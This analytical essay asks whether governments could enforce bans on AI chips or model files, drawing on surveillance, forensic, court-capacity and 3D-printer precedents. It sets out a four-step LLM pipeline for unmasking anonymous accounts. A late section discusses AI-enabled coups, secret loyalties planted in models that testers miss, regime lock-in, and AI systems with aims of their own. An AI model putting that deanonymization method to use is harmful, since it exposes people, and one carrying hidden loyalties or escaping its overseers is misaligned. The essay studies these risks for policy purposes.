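A ban on AI chips has to cover any amount of hardware that can do what the government wants to prevent, and that amount falls over time because developers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. If the calculations needed fall threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cited, a model that takes 10,000 H100-equivalents to train today would take about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. Satellites can find a site with 10,000 of these chips, but 120 would fit in a shipping container.

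The price of a given amount of computing power also falls by about 30 percent a year, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of training a model of a given ability by a little more than a factor of four each year. An older CNAS projection is similar, with the cost falling about a thousandfold in five years. These figures are extrapolations. Research could become harder, or it could slow down if the largest companies had less computing power for experiments.

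In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic argues that if researchers can still publish freely, somebody will probably discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres useless. Another participant replies that a small laboratory is unlikely to discover one, because about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of computing power. Nobody in the exchange offers measurements that would settle the disagreement.

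How much this matters depends on the purpose of the ban. A consolidator that only wants to stay far ahead of everyone else can let small clusters improve, as long as its own improve just as fast. A government that wants to keep a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, out of private hands has to extend the ban to smaller machines each year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, countries that don't trust each other can no longer make a reliable deal, because any of them could have a few undeclared supercomputers.

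### Large clusters, small clusters and consumer devices

Premise 4 is largely true of clusters big enough to train a frontier model. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that owners could declare to inspectors. Plan A estimates that the United States and China would trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, using satellite images, electricity use and the manufacturers' customer records. Epoch AI has traced 78 percent to owners, but it had no power to demand the records. Plan A's estimate assumes that both governments cooperate, which a consolidator acting alone could not count on.

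Plan A also estimates what a secret project could do with chips that inspectors miss. It gives a project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, at a time when the world has 200 million, about a 10 percent chance of building an AI that outperforms top human experts, undetected and before 2040. It gives a much higher chance, about 50 percent, that the agreement itself will collapse or badly weaken by then. The 10 percent comes from a model of events that have never happened, and *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions and that "substantial uncertainty" remains.

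How easily a state could find small clusters, from a few chips to about a thousand, depends on when the owner bought the chips. A state that registered every new chip and required permission for resale, as Plan A would, could know who held nearly all of them. Older chips would be much harder to track. Data centres are already retiring H200s, according to Tang and Tran, and retired chips can pass to smaller owners who are harder to trace. If the state then has to search from outside, satellites and electricity meters won't help much.

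Even at Plan A's success rate, many small clusters would remain in private hands. If 1.5 percent of today's 20.2 million chips stayed untraced, those chips, about 300,000 in all, could run roughly 7,500 to 15,000 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro at the same time. Those copies could not compete with a government that had the other 98.5 percent, but they would still give many people access to an AI that the government had tried to take away.

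Premise 4 fails for phones, laptops and gaming computers. People buy enormous numbers of them for ordinary purposes, so neither a receipt nor a power bill suggests that the owner has a banned model. Plan A estimates that a single frontier training run would need 5 to 10 percent of all such devices in the world, which is hundreds of millions, so a state that only wanted to prevent frontier training could mostly ignore them. But one ordinary computer can already run a smaller model. To stop that, the state would have to restrict computers that people also use for everything else, or look for the model file itself.

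## Finding models through networks, messages and devices

A model file has no serial number, uses no power while it sits on a disk, and can be copied any number of times. A state can find one only when somebody does something with it that leaves a record. The table follows a file from the day someone downloads it.

| Stage | What it exposes | Who may have a record |
|---|---|---|
| Download | A transfer from a site that hosts models | The site and the internet provider |
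| Storage | Nothing, unless the file is on a rented server or in cloud storage | The storage company |
| Running offline | A little extra electricity use | The electricity company |
| Sharing | Another transfer, and another person who knows | The internet provider and the other person |
| Using the output | Text, code or images that an AI may have produced | Whoever receives them |

Storage and offline use are the hardest stages to detect. Someone who uses a hosted model sends every question over the internet, so the company that runs it can keep a full record. When the model is stored on the user's own computer, that computer does all the calculations, and no data has to leave it. Better software for reading network traffic would not help, because there is no traffic to inspect.

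In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) lists privacy as a benefit of small models that run on personal devices, because no cloud company handles the user's data. This also hides the user from a government. But many companies run open-weight models on rented servers, and the owner of those servers could search them.

The output of a banned model is weak evidence as long as people can lawfully use similar models, because an essay or a piece of code rarely shows which model wrote it. Output would be stronger evidence if a consolidator had cut off all public access to AI, since any AI-written work would then be suspicious, though AI-detection software sometimes flags work that a person wrote. A business that sold a service based on a banned model would be much easier to catch, because investigators could become customers and test the model themselves.

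### What an internet provider can see

Most internet traffic is now encrypted, so an internet provider can't read what a customer downloads. It can usually still see which site the customer connected to, when, and how much data came back. Its records might show that a household received 16 gigabytes from Hugging Face one evening, but not which file it was. The amount of data is a clue, but many models on Hugging Face are about the same size.

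Downloads of the largest models stand out more. Kimi K3.1 Pro is three terabytes, which is as much data as a typical American household uses in several months. A small compressed model might be five gigabytes, about the size of a film and much smaller than many video games. Network monitoring could therefore identify people who downloaded the largest models at home, but few of them could run those models at a useful speed. Monitoring would be much worse at identifying people who downloaded small models that work on an ordinary computer.

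### Records from before the ban

Old records may identify people who downloaded a model before a ban, when they had no reason to hide it. The site that hosts a model can log the file, time and network address of every download, as well as the account name if the user signed in. Some developers also asked for personal details. Meta, for example, required people requesting Llama 3 on Hugging Face to give their name, date of birth and country. If a user gave no name, the internet provider might be able to match the network address to a customer.

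These records become less useful with time. Companies delete old logs unless the law forbids it, and internet providers reassign network addresses. British law, for example, lets the government order providers to keep records of the services their customers connect to, but only for up to 12 months. Even a recent record may not identify who downloaded a model, because thousands of people at a university may share one address and many downloads come from automated systems on rented servers. The original site also has no record of people who got their copy from a friend.

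A download record also proves only that the file arrived. Suppose that 12 million people downloaded a model and 2 million of them have since deleted it. If the surviving records identify a quarter of the people who downloaded it, the state gets a list of 3 million people, of whom about 2.5 million, or five in six, still have the model. That is a far higher share than on any list software could produce by scanning the whole population.

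But old records would help the state only once. The other 7.5 million holders would be no easier to find the following year, and once the state had worked through its list, they could guess that they were not on it. Holders could also keep making copies, which a download log from before the ban would not show.

If the state watched new downloads, it could match each one to a customer before anyone deleted the records, and act while the file was probably still on the disk. But the main repositories would presumably have removed the model once the ban began, so the state would have to look for transfers from foreign sites or between private individuals. People who downloaded a model after the ban would also know they were breaking the law. Some holders would try to hide their copies, which would make every kind of trace less reliable.

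### Reading messages and identifying anonymous accounts

Many people who run models at home discuss online which models they use and on what hardware. A keyword search for "Kimi" would return everyone who mentions it, and a language model could then separate people who seem to run it themselves from journalists, critics and customers of a hosted version. The language model could do the same with email if the email company can open the messages. In apps with end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the state would usually need access to one of their devices.

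Many of these accounts are anonymous, which used to give their owners some protection because identifying them took an investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could identify such people instead. They summarised the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave the summaries to an AI agent that could search the web.

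The agent identified 226 of the 338 people, or 67 percent. It named the wrong person in 25 cases and mostly declined to guess in the rest, so 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Running it cost between $1 and $4 per person. Lermen and colleagues also tried the method on interviews with 33 scientists, from which the publisher had removed some identifying details. The agent appeared to identify nine of the scientists correctly and two wrongly.

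They also tested a more systematic method that a state could run on a large scale. It has four steps:

1. A language model extracts clues from a person's posts, such as their job, city and interests.
2. Software searches a database for the profiles that best fit those clues.
3. A more capable model compares the likeliest candidates and picks one or none.
4. The system rates its confidence and gives an answer only above a chosen level.

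The system tried to match each of 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. With the confidence level set so that 99 percent of its answers were right, it matched 45.1 percent of the profiles. An older method without language models matched 0.1 percent. The search alone matched 4.4 percent, so most of the improvement came from the careful comparison in the third step.

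Performance falls fairly slowly as the number of candidates grows. At 90 percent accuracy, the system matched 68 percent of people among 1,000 candidates and 55 percent among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues project that it would match about 27 percent among 100 million, but this extrapolates across a thousandfold increase in candidates and could be far off.

The test accounts were also easier to identify than most. Their owners had publicly linked them to their real names, so the owners probably hadn't been careful about what else they revealed. Every person in the LinkedIn test had a matching account, and more of the system's answers would be wrong if many people had none.

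People who write more are easier to identify. In another test, the system matched Reddit users by the films they discussed in different forums. At 90 percent accuracy, it matched 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who asked one question about a banned model would therefore be much harder to identify than someone who had spent years giving advice.

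Lermen and colleagues note that the AI relied on clues that a skilled human investigator would also recognise. Its much lower cost is strong evidence for premise 3, that AI makes finding violators cheaper. At $1 to $4 each, a state could investigate a million anonymous accounts for at most $4 million. If the agent did as well as it did on Hacker News, it would name about 670,000 people correctly and 74,000 wrongly.

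But identifying someone who wrote about a model doesn't prove that they have it. They may have exaggerated, used somebody else's computer or since deleted the file. The method also can't find people who have never discussed their models.

### Monitoring researchers

A government could also concentrate on the people most able to develop or improve advanced AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help countries check each other's compliance with a treaty against certain kinds of AI research. Scher estimates that the relevant researchers probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, far fewer than the people who might have a model file.

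Some measures apply to known AI companies. Inspectors could install monitoring software on work computers, station auditors in offices, and have AI review all the companies' code for signs of banned research. Researchers might have to work in secure rooms without personal devices, submit their plans and results for approval, or certify with several colleagues that their company was complying.

Scher suggests looking for secret projects through interviews, lie detectors, search warrants, sting operations and intelligence gathering, though he notes that scientists have not established that lie detectors work reliably for screening. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more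 than $2 billion since 2010.

These measures would find organisations more easily than individuals because more people know what an organisation is doing. Suppose each person who knows about a banned model has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 20 employees know, there is a 33 percent chance that at least one will report it. If the holder lives with two people who know, the chance is about 4 percent. Rewards for reporting would raise both figures, but if nobody else knows, the chance would remain zero.

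AI research that takes little computing power can be hard to detect. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind two leading models from 2024, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He considers clusters that small "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find all of them. Researchers would still need more chips to test whether many of their ideas work at a larger scale.

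Criminal penalties would probably discourage most researchers. Scher guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. The estimate may not apply to people who just keep a model, since they don't need colleagues, funding or a career in the field.

Monitoring researchers will become less useful as AI systems take over their work. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than people, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. A state could identify every human researcher and still miss a computer doing research on its own. Scher also warns that governments could use some of these measures for political repression.

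### Matching files on a device

If the state can examine a device, it can look for the model directly. The usual method is to compare the device's files with a list of known files. Software turns each file into a short code called a hash. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files almost never share one by accident. The software can therefore recognise a banned file without anyone opening it.

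Britain uses this method at its borders to find images of child sexual abuse. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the police have a database of millions of known files, and a scan takes about 15 seconds to show whether a phone contains any of them. The scan alerts the officer without showing the image. In trials, more than 80 percent of the people asked agreed to a scan. Officers examined 44 devices and got useful intelligence from 70 percent of them. That share is so high that officers presumably asked people they already suspected, so it is a poor guide to what they would find among ordinary travellers.

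Under the new law, an officer who reasonably suspects that a device contains such material can require its owner to unlock it. Anyone who refuses without reasonable cause commits an offence, and officers can seize the device for a full examination. But the quick scan finds only material already in the database, so it would miss a new image even if the image was plainly illegal.

The same problem would be far more common with AI models. Changing even one weight gives the file a new hash, so the scan would miss any fine-tuned or compressed version that wasn't on the list. The state could add popular versions to the list, but anyone could make a new version that the scan would miss.

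A more thorough examination could identify many of these altered models. A fine-tuned model usually has the same number and size of layers as the original, and most of its weights stay close to their old values, so software could measure how similar the two are. Large model files are also fairly easy to notice on a disk. But this examination would take longer than 15 seconds, and it wouldn't reveal that a new model had been trained on the original's outputs.

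Police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang have already used file matching across the regional capital, Urumqi. They made residents install an app that searched their phones for about 50,000 files that the police considered violent or terrorist. Human Rights Watch (2023) analysed a leaked police database and found that the app had made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones over nine months in 2017 and 2018. The city had about 3.5 million residents. The app found listed files on about 1,400 phones, or one in 860.

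The low rate doesn't show how many people had ever kept such files. Some may have deleted them when the app became compulsory, and others may have had versions that weren't on the list. The list was also broad. Human Rights Watch found that 57 percent of the different files the app matched were common religious material, including readings from the Quran. A list police used about a year later had over 21,000 more entries.

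Urumqi is the best evidence that a state could search a large population for banned files. The search there was possible before today's language models existed because comparing hashes is simple and takes little computing power. It depended on the power to force people to install the app, which most governments don't have and better AI would not give them.

### Devices that restrict their owners

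A government could avoid much of the work of searching devices by requiring them to search themselves. North Korea goes furthest in this. *A smuggled North Korean smartphone reveals how the regime censors information* (Nolan, 2025) describes a phone that the media organisation Daily NK smuggled out of the country in late 2024. The phone took a screenshot every five minutes and stored it in a file that the owner could see but only the authorities could open. It also replaced words popular in South Korea with government-approved ones and had no access to the global internet.

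North Korean devices also check files for digital signatures, codes that show where a file came from. According to NK News, this stops owners from installing unapproved apps or opening media from abroad. A model from Hugging Face would presumably have no approved signature, so the phone would block it even if it weren't on a list of known files. Daily NK also identified a hidden app that links each phone and its user to a permanent number. The app starts whenever the phone does and requests permission to read stored files.

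AI could make the screenshots much more useful. A phone used for four hours a day would take about 17,500 a year. At Patel's assumed price and 1,000 tokens per screenshot, a model could read them all for less than $2. The state would still need to collect the screenshots or run the model on the phone.

Even so, North Korea hasn't been able to rely on its devices alone. *Digital Surveillance in North Korea* (Williams and Slavney, 2024) reports that by some estimates one in 20 people is part of the surveillance system, and that officers stop people in the street to check their phones. People who are caught can often pay a bribe to avoid serious punishment. Electricity shortages also limit the spread of cameras and other networked equipment. 38 North's *Project Reveal* (2022) says smartphones are particularly difficult for the state to control. Some owners have got around the restrictions, and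 NK News reports that the government drafted new penalties in response. Foreign phones don't have these controls, so officials have to find them in other ways.

In a democracy, a company is more likely than the government to control a device's software. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos against a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to Apple's cloud storage. The phones would compare hashes, which are short codes computed from the images. Apple designed these to stay the same when someone resized or slightly altered a picture. After about 30 matches, Apple staff would review the images and could report the owner.

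Apple planned to install this through an ordinary software update, so it would have reached iPhones people already owned, except those too old for the update. It would not have reached phones from other manufacturers. Critics feared that governments would make Apple scan for other kinds of files. Apple said it would refuse, but it postponed the plan the next month and abandoned it in December 2022. An Apple executive later made much the same argument as the critics, writing that scanning for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance.

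Most personal computers already have software that could do something similar. Windows comes with an antivirus program that checks files against descriptions of known threats that Microsoft regularly updates. If a government ordered Microsoft to add a list of banned models, the change could reach hundreds of millions of computers within days. This may be the quickest way for a democratic government to search for model files. But the program would miss many altered models, and it doesn't run on other operating systems, such as Linux, which is popular with AI developers.

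### Printers that refuse to make guns

American states are trying a related approach with 3D printers, which can make gun parts from downloaded designs. New York passed the first such law in May 2026, according to *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026). The law could require new printers to compare every design with a library of gun parts and refuse to print anything too similar. The requirement would start in 2029 at the earliest, or later if an expert panel decided that the technology wasn't ready. Legislators in Washington and Colorado have proposed similar bills, according to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*.

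California's law, which the governor signed in September, has an even less certain start date. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), the state has to wait for ASTM International, a private standards organisation, to publish a standard for the blocking technology. The state then has two years to write its rules, and the ban on selling printers without the technology begins a year later. If ASTM published a standard in mid-2027 and the state took the full two years, the ban would start in mid-2030. If there is no standard by July 2029, the state can stop checking for one. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, expects ASTM never to publish one because the technology can't work.

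Experts disagree about that. An employee of a company that develops shape-comparison software told Lieb that the software was ready to use. The head of the Association of 3D Printing supports the laws but doesn't think they will work, since criminals will change their designs or print them elsewhere. There could also be false alarms. A digital rights advocate gave the example of an S-shaped wall hanger, which might look like a part that turns a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun.

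EFF, a digital rights group, argues that new designs will always outpace the library, and that the same system could later block copyrighted or political material. The growing list in Urumqi shows that this kind of expansion is realistic, though Urumqi is under a very different government.

California's law restricts the sale of 3D printers that lack blocking technology but exempts existing machines (Udinmwen, 2026, *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*). An earlier version of the bill would have made it a crime to disable the technology in order to make guns, but the legislature removed that provision. More than 3 million 3D printers already exist worldwide, by the association's estimate, which means many people will be able to use older machines for years.

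The same would be true of computers if only new ones had to block banned models. If owners replaced a sixth of the remaining old computers each year, about a third would still be in use after six years, and people could use them to run models they had already downloaded. A ban on selling unrestricted computers would also affect almost every household and business, whereas relatively few people own a 3D printer.

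Requiring AI chips to run only approved models, an option Scher considers, would affect far fewer people and avoid the need to recognise every banned model. It would complement the location checks proposed for exported chips. But Scher notes that the approach covers only chips that inspectors monitor, and that its closest precedent, technology meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record.

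| Device | Who controls the software | What happens to older or foreign devices |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean phones | The state | Foreign phones lack the controls, so officials have to find them |
| Phones in Urumqi | The owner, except for the compulsory police app | Police put the app on existing phones, and a similar one on travellers' phones at the border |
| iPhones under Apple's 2021 plan | Apple | An update would have reached most existing iPhones, but no other phones |
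| 3D printers under California's law | The manufacturer | Owners can keep existing printers |
| AI chips that run only approved models (proposed) | The chipmaker, under inspectors' supervision | Unmonitored chips remain unrestricted |

### Which holders the state would probably find

Companies with banned models would be the easiest holders to find. They often use rented servers, several employees usually know which models the company runs, and customers can see the results. A state could also find many individuals who had downloaded a model under their own names shortly before the ban, or who had written a lot about it online. For these groups, premise 4 is mostly true, and AI would make the search much cheaper.

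The state would probably miss a person who downloaded a small model years earlier, runs it offline on an ordinary computer and never mentions it to anyone. The download records may no longer exist, and neither power use nor network traffic would reveal the model. The state would have to search the computer or control its software to find it.

Nobody knows how many holders are like this, but they make the average detection probability misleading. In the earlier example, a chance of punishment above 4 percent a year was enough to make a typical holder give up a model. Suppose that half of all holders face a 20 percent chance each year and the other half almost none. The average is about 10 percent, well above 4 percent, but the safer half have little reason to comply if they realise how safe they are. They could also give copies to the people who complied.

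These holders would mostly have small models, which a consolidator could ignore if it only wanted to stay far ahead. A government that believed a small model could help someone build a biological weapon would have to either leave such models in place or monitor ordinary people's devices.

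## From detection to seizure and punishment

Even if monitoring gave a government an error-free list of one million people who hold a banned model, it would still have to search their homes, examine their computers, prove its cases and punish the offenders. England and Wales are a good place to estimate the work involved because they publish detailed figures on courts and policing, and Parliament has already made it a crime to possess one kind of AI model. A million holders would be about one in 60 people there.

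### What a million cases would require

The police could probably manage a million searches. If four officers spent a day on each, including the warrant paperwork, the searches would take 4 million working days. That is a year's work for about 18,000 officers, or an eighth of all the police in England and Wales.

Examining the computers would be much harder. Devon and Cornwall Police say a case in their forensic queue involves three devices on average, after staff have set aside the less relevant ones. At that rate, a million holders would produce 3 million devices. According to the Forensic Capability Network's *National Forensic Strategic Threat and Risk Assessment (ForSTRA) 2026* (2026), about 26,000 devices are already awaiting analysis across the two countries. The ban would make that queue more than 100 times as long. If a device now waits three months on average, the police examine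 about 104,000 a year, and 3 million would take them 29 years.

The three-month figure is a guess, and the true queue is probably longer than 26,000. Jayne Meir, who leads on digital forensics for the police chiefs, explained why in evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee for *Forensic science* (2025). A seized phone may not reach a forensic unit for weeks or months, and police forces start counting at different points. In Devon and Cornwall, 81 of the 395 waiting cases had waited more than a year.

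Automation has not shortened the queue so far. In 2022, the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found more than 25,000 devices waiting to be examined (*An inspection into how well the police and other agencies use digital forensics*). Police forces have since bought more tools for extracting and sorting data, but the Forensic Capability Network reports that waiting times have risen by 32 percent and that about 40 percent of digital forensics posts are vacant. In one force's trial, automation processed cases 55 percent faster and saved 9.5 hours on each, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *NPCC Responds to HMICFRS Inspection on Digital Forensics* (2022). If that means each case took 55 percent less time, it took about 8 hours instead of 17. At that rate, a million cases would still need around 5,000 full-time examiners.

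A possession ban might not need a full examination, though, because investigators would only have to find a large file, whereas they usually have to read messages and work out what somebody did. If software took ten minutes to check an unlocked computer, about 300 people could get through 3 million devices in a year. The police would have to show that the software was reliable (forensic units already spend about 4,500 working days a year testing their tools), and a locked computer or a disputed file would still need an expert. Even so, better AI would help most at this stage.

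The courts would come under pressure next. The Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026) shows that magistrates' courts, which handle less serious offences without a jury, completed 1.46 million cases in 2025. The Crown Court, which handles serious ones, completed 114,490. An offence with a five-year maximum sentence, like the one in section 72, could go to either court.

| Stage | What a million holders would need | Current capacity in England and Wales | Comparison |
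|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 4 million officer-days | About 145,000 officers | An eighth of them for a year |
| Full forensic examination | 3 million devices | Perhaps 104,000 devices a year | 29 years |
| Magistrates' courts | 1 million cases | 1,461,268 cases a year | 8 months of all their work |
| Crown Court | 1 million cases | 114,490 cases a year | Almost 9 years of all its work |
| Prison, if one holder in ten serves three months | 25,000 places for a year | 87,334 prisoners in June 2025 | 29 percent more prisoners |

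The prison population figure is from the Ministry of Justice (2026). The other prison figures are based on the state spreading the sentences evenly over a year. If it sent every holder to prison for a year, it would need more than eleven times as many prison places as it now has prisoners.

So forensic examination would reach capacity first with today's methods, and the Crown Court would if software sped up the examinations. Most defendants plead guilty, but a small minority who didn't would overwhelm the court. If 3 percent of the million holders insisted on a jury, they would need 30,000 trials, while only about 13,000 Crown Court trials went ahead as planned in 2025. Many holders could contest the charge, for example by arguing that they didn't know what the file was.

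The courts also have other crimes to deal with. If the state gave a tenth of the Crown Court's time to the ban, the court could handle about 11,400 ban cases a year. Each of the million holders would then face a 1.1 percent chance of punishment, well below the 4 percent that deterred a typical holder in the earlier example. A tenth of the magistrates' time would cover 146,000 cases, or nearly 15 percent of holders. At that rate, a penalty would have to cost the holder about $14,000 to outweigh a benefit of $2,000 a year, which is a large penalty for an offence that a magistrate deals with in minutes.

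Even simplified prosecutions can build up a backlog. Under the Single Justice Procedure, one magistrate decides a minor case from the papers, without a hearing, if the offence doesn't carry a prison sentence. Such cases made up half of the 373,084 open in the magistrates' courts in September 2025, and their number had grown by 17 percent in a year, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2025). By the end of the year they were also taking considerably longer, according to the ministry's *Criminal court statistics quarterly, October to December 2025*. AI could draft the papers, summarise the evidence and, if a legislature allowed it, decide the cases.

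These figures are for a ban on model files. A ban on chips would produce few enough cases that the capacity to search and prosecute would mostly not be a problem. If 2,000 organisations kept unregistered clusters, the state could search all of them within weeks, and prosecuting every one would take up less than 2 percent of the Crown Court's yearly work.

### Penalties without a trial

A government with a long list and few courts would look for penalties that software can impose. Speed cameras are the best-known example. The Cochrane review *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (Wilson and colleagues, 2010) collected 35 studies. In those that measured crashes that killed or badly injured someone, such crashes fell by 11 to 44 percent near the cameras. The reviewers thought the studies were of moderate quality at best, but nearly all of them found a benefit.

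Automatic fines suit speeding better than possession of a banned model. A speed camera records the offence itself, and the number plate can be traced to an owner. The driver will probably pass the same camera again next week and can comply by slowing down. An automatic fine for possession would have to rely on something like an old download record. In the earlier example, one person in six on such a list had already deleted the model, so if a million fines were issued, about 167,000 would go to people who had done nothing wrong. If even a tenth of all recipients appealed, the courts would have to hold 100,000 hearings.

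France tried something closer to a possession ban with its law against file-sharing, known as HADOPI after the agency that ran it. The system worked in steps:

1. Companies working for the film and music industries joined file-sharing networks and recorded the network addresses of people who were sharing copyrighted files.
2. The agency asked internet providers whose addresses they were, and emailed those customers a warning.
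3. If the agency caught the same connection again within six months, it sent a second warning, this time with a letter.
4. After a third time within a year, it could refer the customer to a prosecutor, who could seek a fine of up to €1,500.

The offence was failing to secure one's internet connection, so nobody had to prove who had been at the keyboard. A possession ban could likewise make a computer's owner responsible for whatever is on it.

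The agency sent its first warnings in October 2010 and had sent more than 12 million by 2020. By then, according to the French news site Next INpact, it had cost the public €82 million, and the courts had imposed about €87,000 in fines. It was nearly useless as a way of punishing people, but it may still have changed their behavior.

Two studies disagree about whether France's graduated response law against piracy worked. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared sales on Apple's iTunes store in France with sales in similar countries, and found that French sales of songs rose by 22.5 percent and albums by 25 percent relative to the others. *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 2,000 French internet users and found that the law had not reduced piracy.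 Some people, especially those with many friends who also pirated, had switched to sources that the enforcement agency didn't monitor.

Both could be right, since someone can buy more music and still pirate some. The rise in sales began while Parliament was debating the law, more than a year before anyone received a warning, so publicity probably mattered more than the emails. That resembles the early months of Prohibition, when people obeyed because they didn't yet know how weak enforcement would be. French listeners also had a cheap, legal way to get the same songs, and holders of a banned model would have a similar option if hosted models stayed legal.

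HADOPI detected people while they were sharing files but never tried to delete the songs from their disks. Someone who got a warning could stop sharing and keep the whole collection. A similar system for AI models might slow their spread, but it would not remove existing copies.

Other penalties can hurt more than a small fine and don't require a trial. In February 2022 the Canadian government used emergency powers to stop protests by truck drivers, and within days banks had frozen about 280 accounts without court orders. China keeps a public list of people who have disobeyed court judgments, mostly by not paying debts. By the end of 2018, the authorities had blocked 17.5 million attempts by people on the list to buy plane tickets, and they reported that millions had settled their debts. These are official figures, but it is plausible that people will pay a debt to be able to travel.

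A penalty like this lasts until the person complies, so it works best when compliance is easy to prove. A debtor can show a receipt, and the owner of an AI chip can hand it in. But someone who has deleted a model can't prove that no other copy exists, so the state has to either take their word for it or keep punishing people who have obeyed.

### Disabling things from a distance

The easiest way to enforce a ban is to make the banned model or chip stop working, which for chips could replace most of the process from detection to punishment. If AI chips had the kind of switch that Plan A proposes and needed regular permission to keep running, a regulator could turn off an unregistered cluster without finding the building. A chip that stops only when it receives a shutdown signal would keep running if the signal never arrived. Neither design would help with chips already sold unless their makers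 can add the switch through a software update.

Companies and governments have also deleted files from other people's devices. In 2009 Amazon removed copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindles because the seller didn't have the rights to the book. In January 2025 the FBI announced that it had deleted Chinese spyware from about 4,250 American computers, with a court's permission and mostly without the owners noticing.

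Each deletion used a connection that already existed. Amazon controls the Kindle's software, and the spying program was built to accept commands over the internet, including one to delete itself. A model file can't receive commands, so the state would again have to rely on whoever controls the operating system, and an update can't reach a disk that is disconnected and in storage.

### The other copies

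Seizing a chip leaves its holder with one chip fewer, but police who seize a disk with a model on it know only that the person had at least one copy. There may be another on an old laptop, on a rented server or at a friend's house, and the holder may have forgotten about it.

If a holder has three copies and a search has an independent 80 percent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all three is about 51 percent. The state could search again later or supervise people after conviction, but supervision is expensive too. The probation service in England and Wales had a caseload of 248,568 people at the end of 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice. Adding a million former holders would make that caseload about five times as large.

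Copies can also spread faster than the state removes them. If enforcement cut the number of holders from 1 million to 10,000, and everyone with a copy then gave it to one new person a month, there would be more than a million holders again within seven months. That is an extreme case, since people who had just seen 990,000 others get into trouble would be careful about whom they shared with. If each holder shared only once every two years, recovery would take more than a decade, and by then the model would be very old. Fear of punishment could therefore slow the spread a good deal even if the state never found the last copies.

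### Who carries out the orders

The process described so far depends on police, examiners and judges doing their jobs. But they might refuse, warn a suspect or take a bribe, as many Prohibition agents did. Rulers have always needed thousands of people to go along with an unpopular policy, and this has limited what they can do.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this limit. Soldiers, civil servants and ordinary workers have power over a leader because the leader needs them. If AI systems could do their jobs, the leader would no longer need them. The paper describes three ways this might lead to a coup. A head of state or a company could openly make AI systems loyal to one person. Someone could build in a secret loyalty that testers miss. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan and carry out a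 takeover. Davidson discusses the argument at length in AXRP's *46* (2025), a podcast interview that begins with how coups work without AI.

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman go further and ask how long a regime could last if it relied on AI that can do everything people can. Human institutions drift because officials die and their successors want different things. An AI system's goals are stored as data, so the regime could keep exact backups, compare the working systems with the originals and replace any that had changed. If the regime also had no serious rival, they think it could keep pursuing the same aims for millions of years or more. This depends on someone first working out how to give an AI exactly the goals they intend.

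A possession ban would need much less than that. AI systems can already do a lot of the office work, such as sorting alerts, drafting warrants and preparing cases, which leaves fewer clerks who might deliberately lose a file. But people still have to enter homes and seize computers, because no police force has robots that can do this routinely. For now, a government would need its 18,000 officers to cooperate.

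One objection to the idea that AI enforcers would be loyal is that they might refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves want developers to train AI systems not to help anyone seize power, and a model with that training might refuse to round up a government's critics. It might still comply with an ordinary-looking request to check whether a file is on a list. A government could also use an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so this protection is weakest against a consolidator that has its own engineers.

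Another objection is that the ruler has to trust the AI. In a comment on LessWrong's copy of *AI-enabled coups*, a reader points out that someone who uses AI to seize power can't easily also use people to keep the AI under control. If the systems had aims of their own, the ruler would already have got rid of everyone who could have stopped them. A sensible ruler would therefore keep a lot of human staff, which would restore some of the check that staff place on a ruler's power. But not every ruler is sensible, and one who feared a revolt more than a software failure might rely on the AI anyway.

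People would also have to maintain the system. They would be far fewer than East Germany's informers, but each would have more power. A corrupt administrator could delete ten thousand names from a database, protecting far more people than a policeman who warns a suspect. In 2013 a single contractor, Edward Snowden, exposed the National Security Agency's surveillance programmes.

Rivals inside the government may be a ruler's biggest problem. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two thirds of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed about a tenth. AI police would protect a ruler from the public, but ministers and generals would fight over who gives the AI its orders. An alliance of several countries would have the same problem from the start,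 because each member would worry that another had secretly made the AI loyal to itself.

I find it hard to say which of these will matter most.

 

### East Germany in 1989

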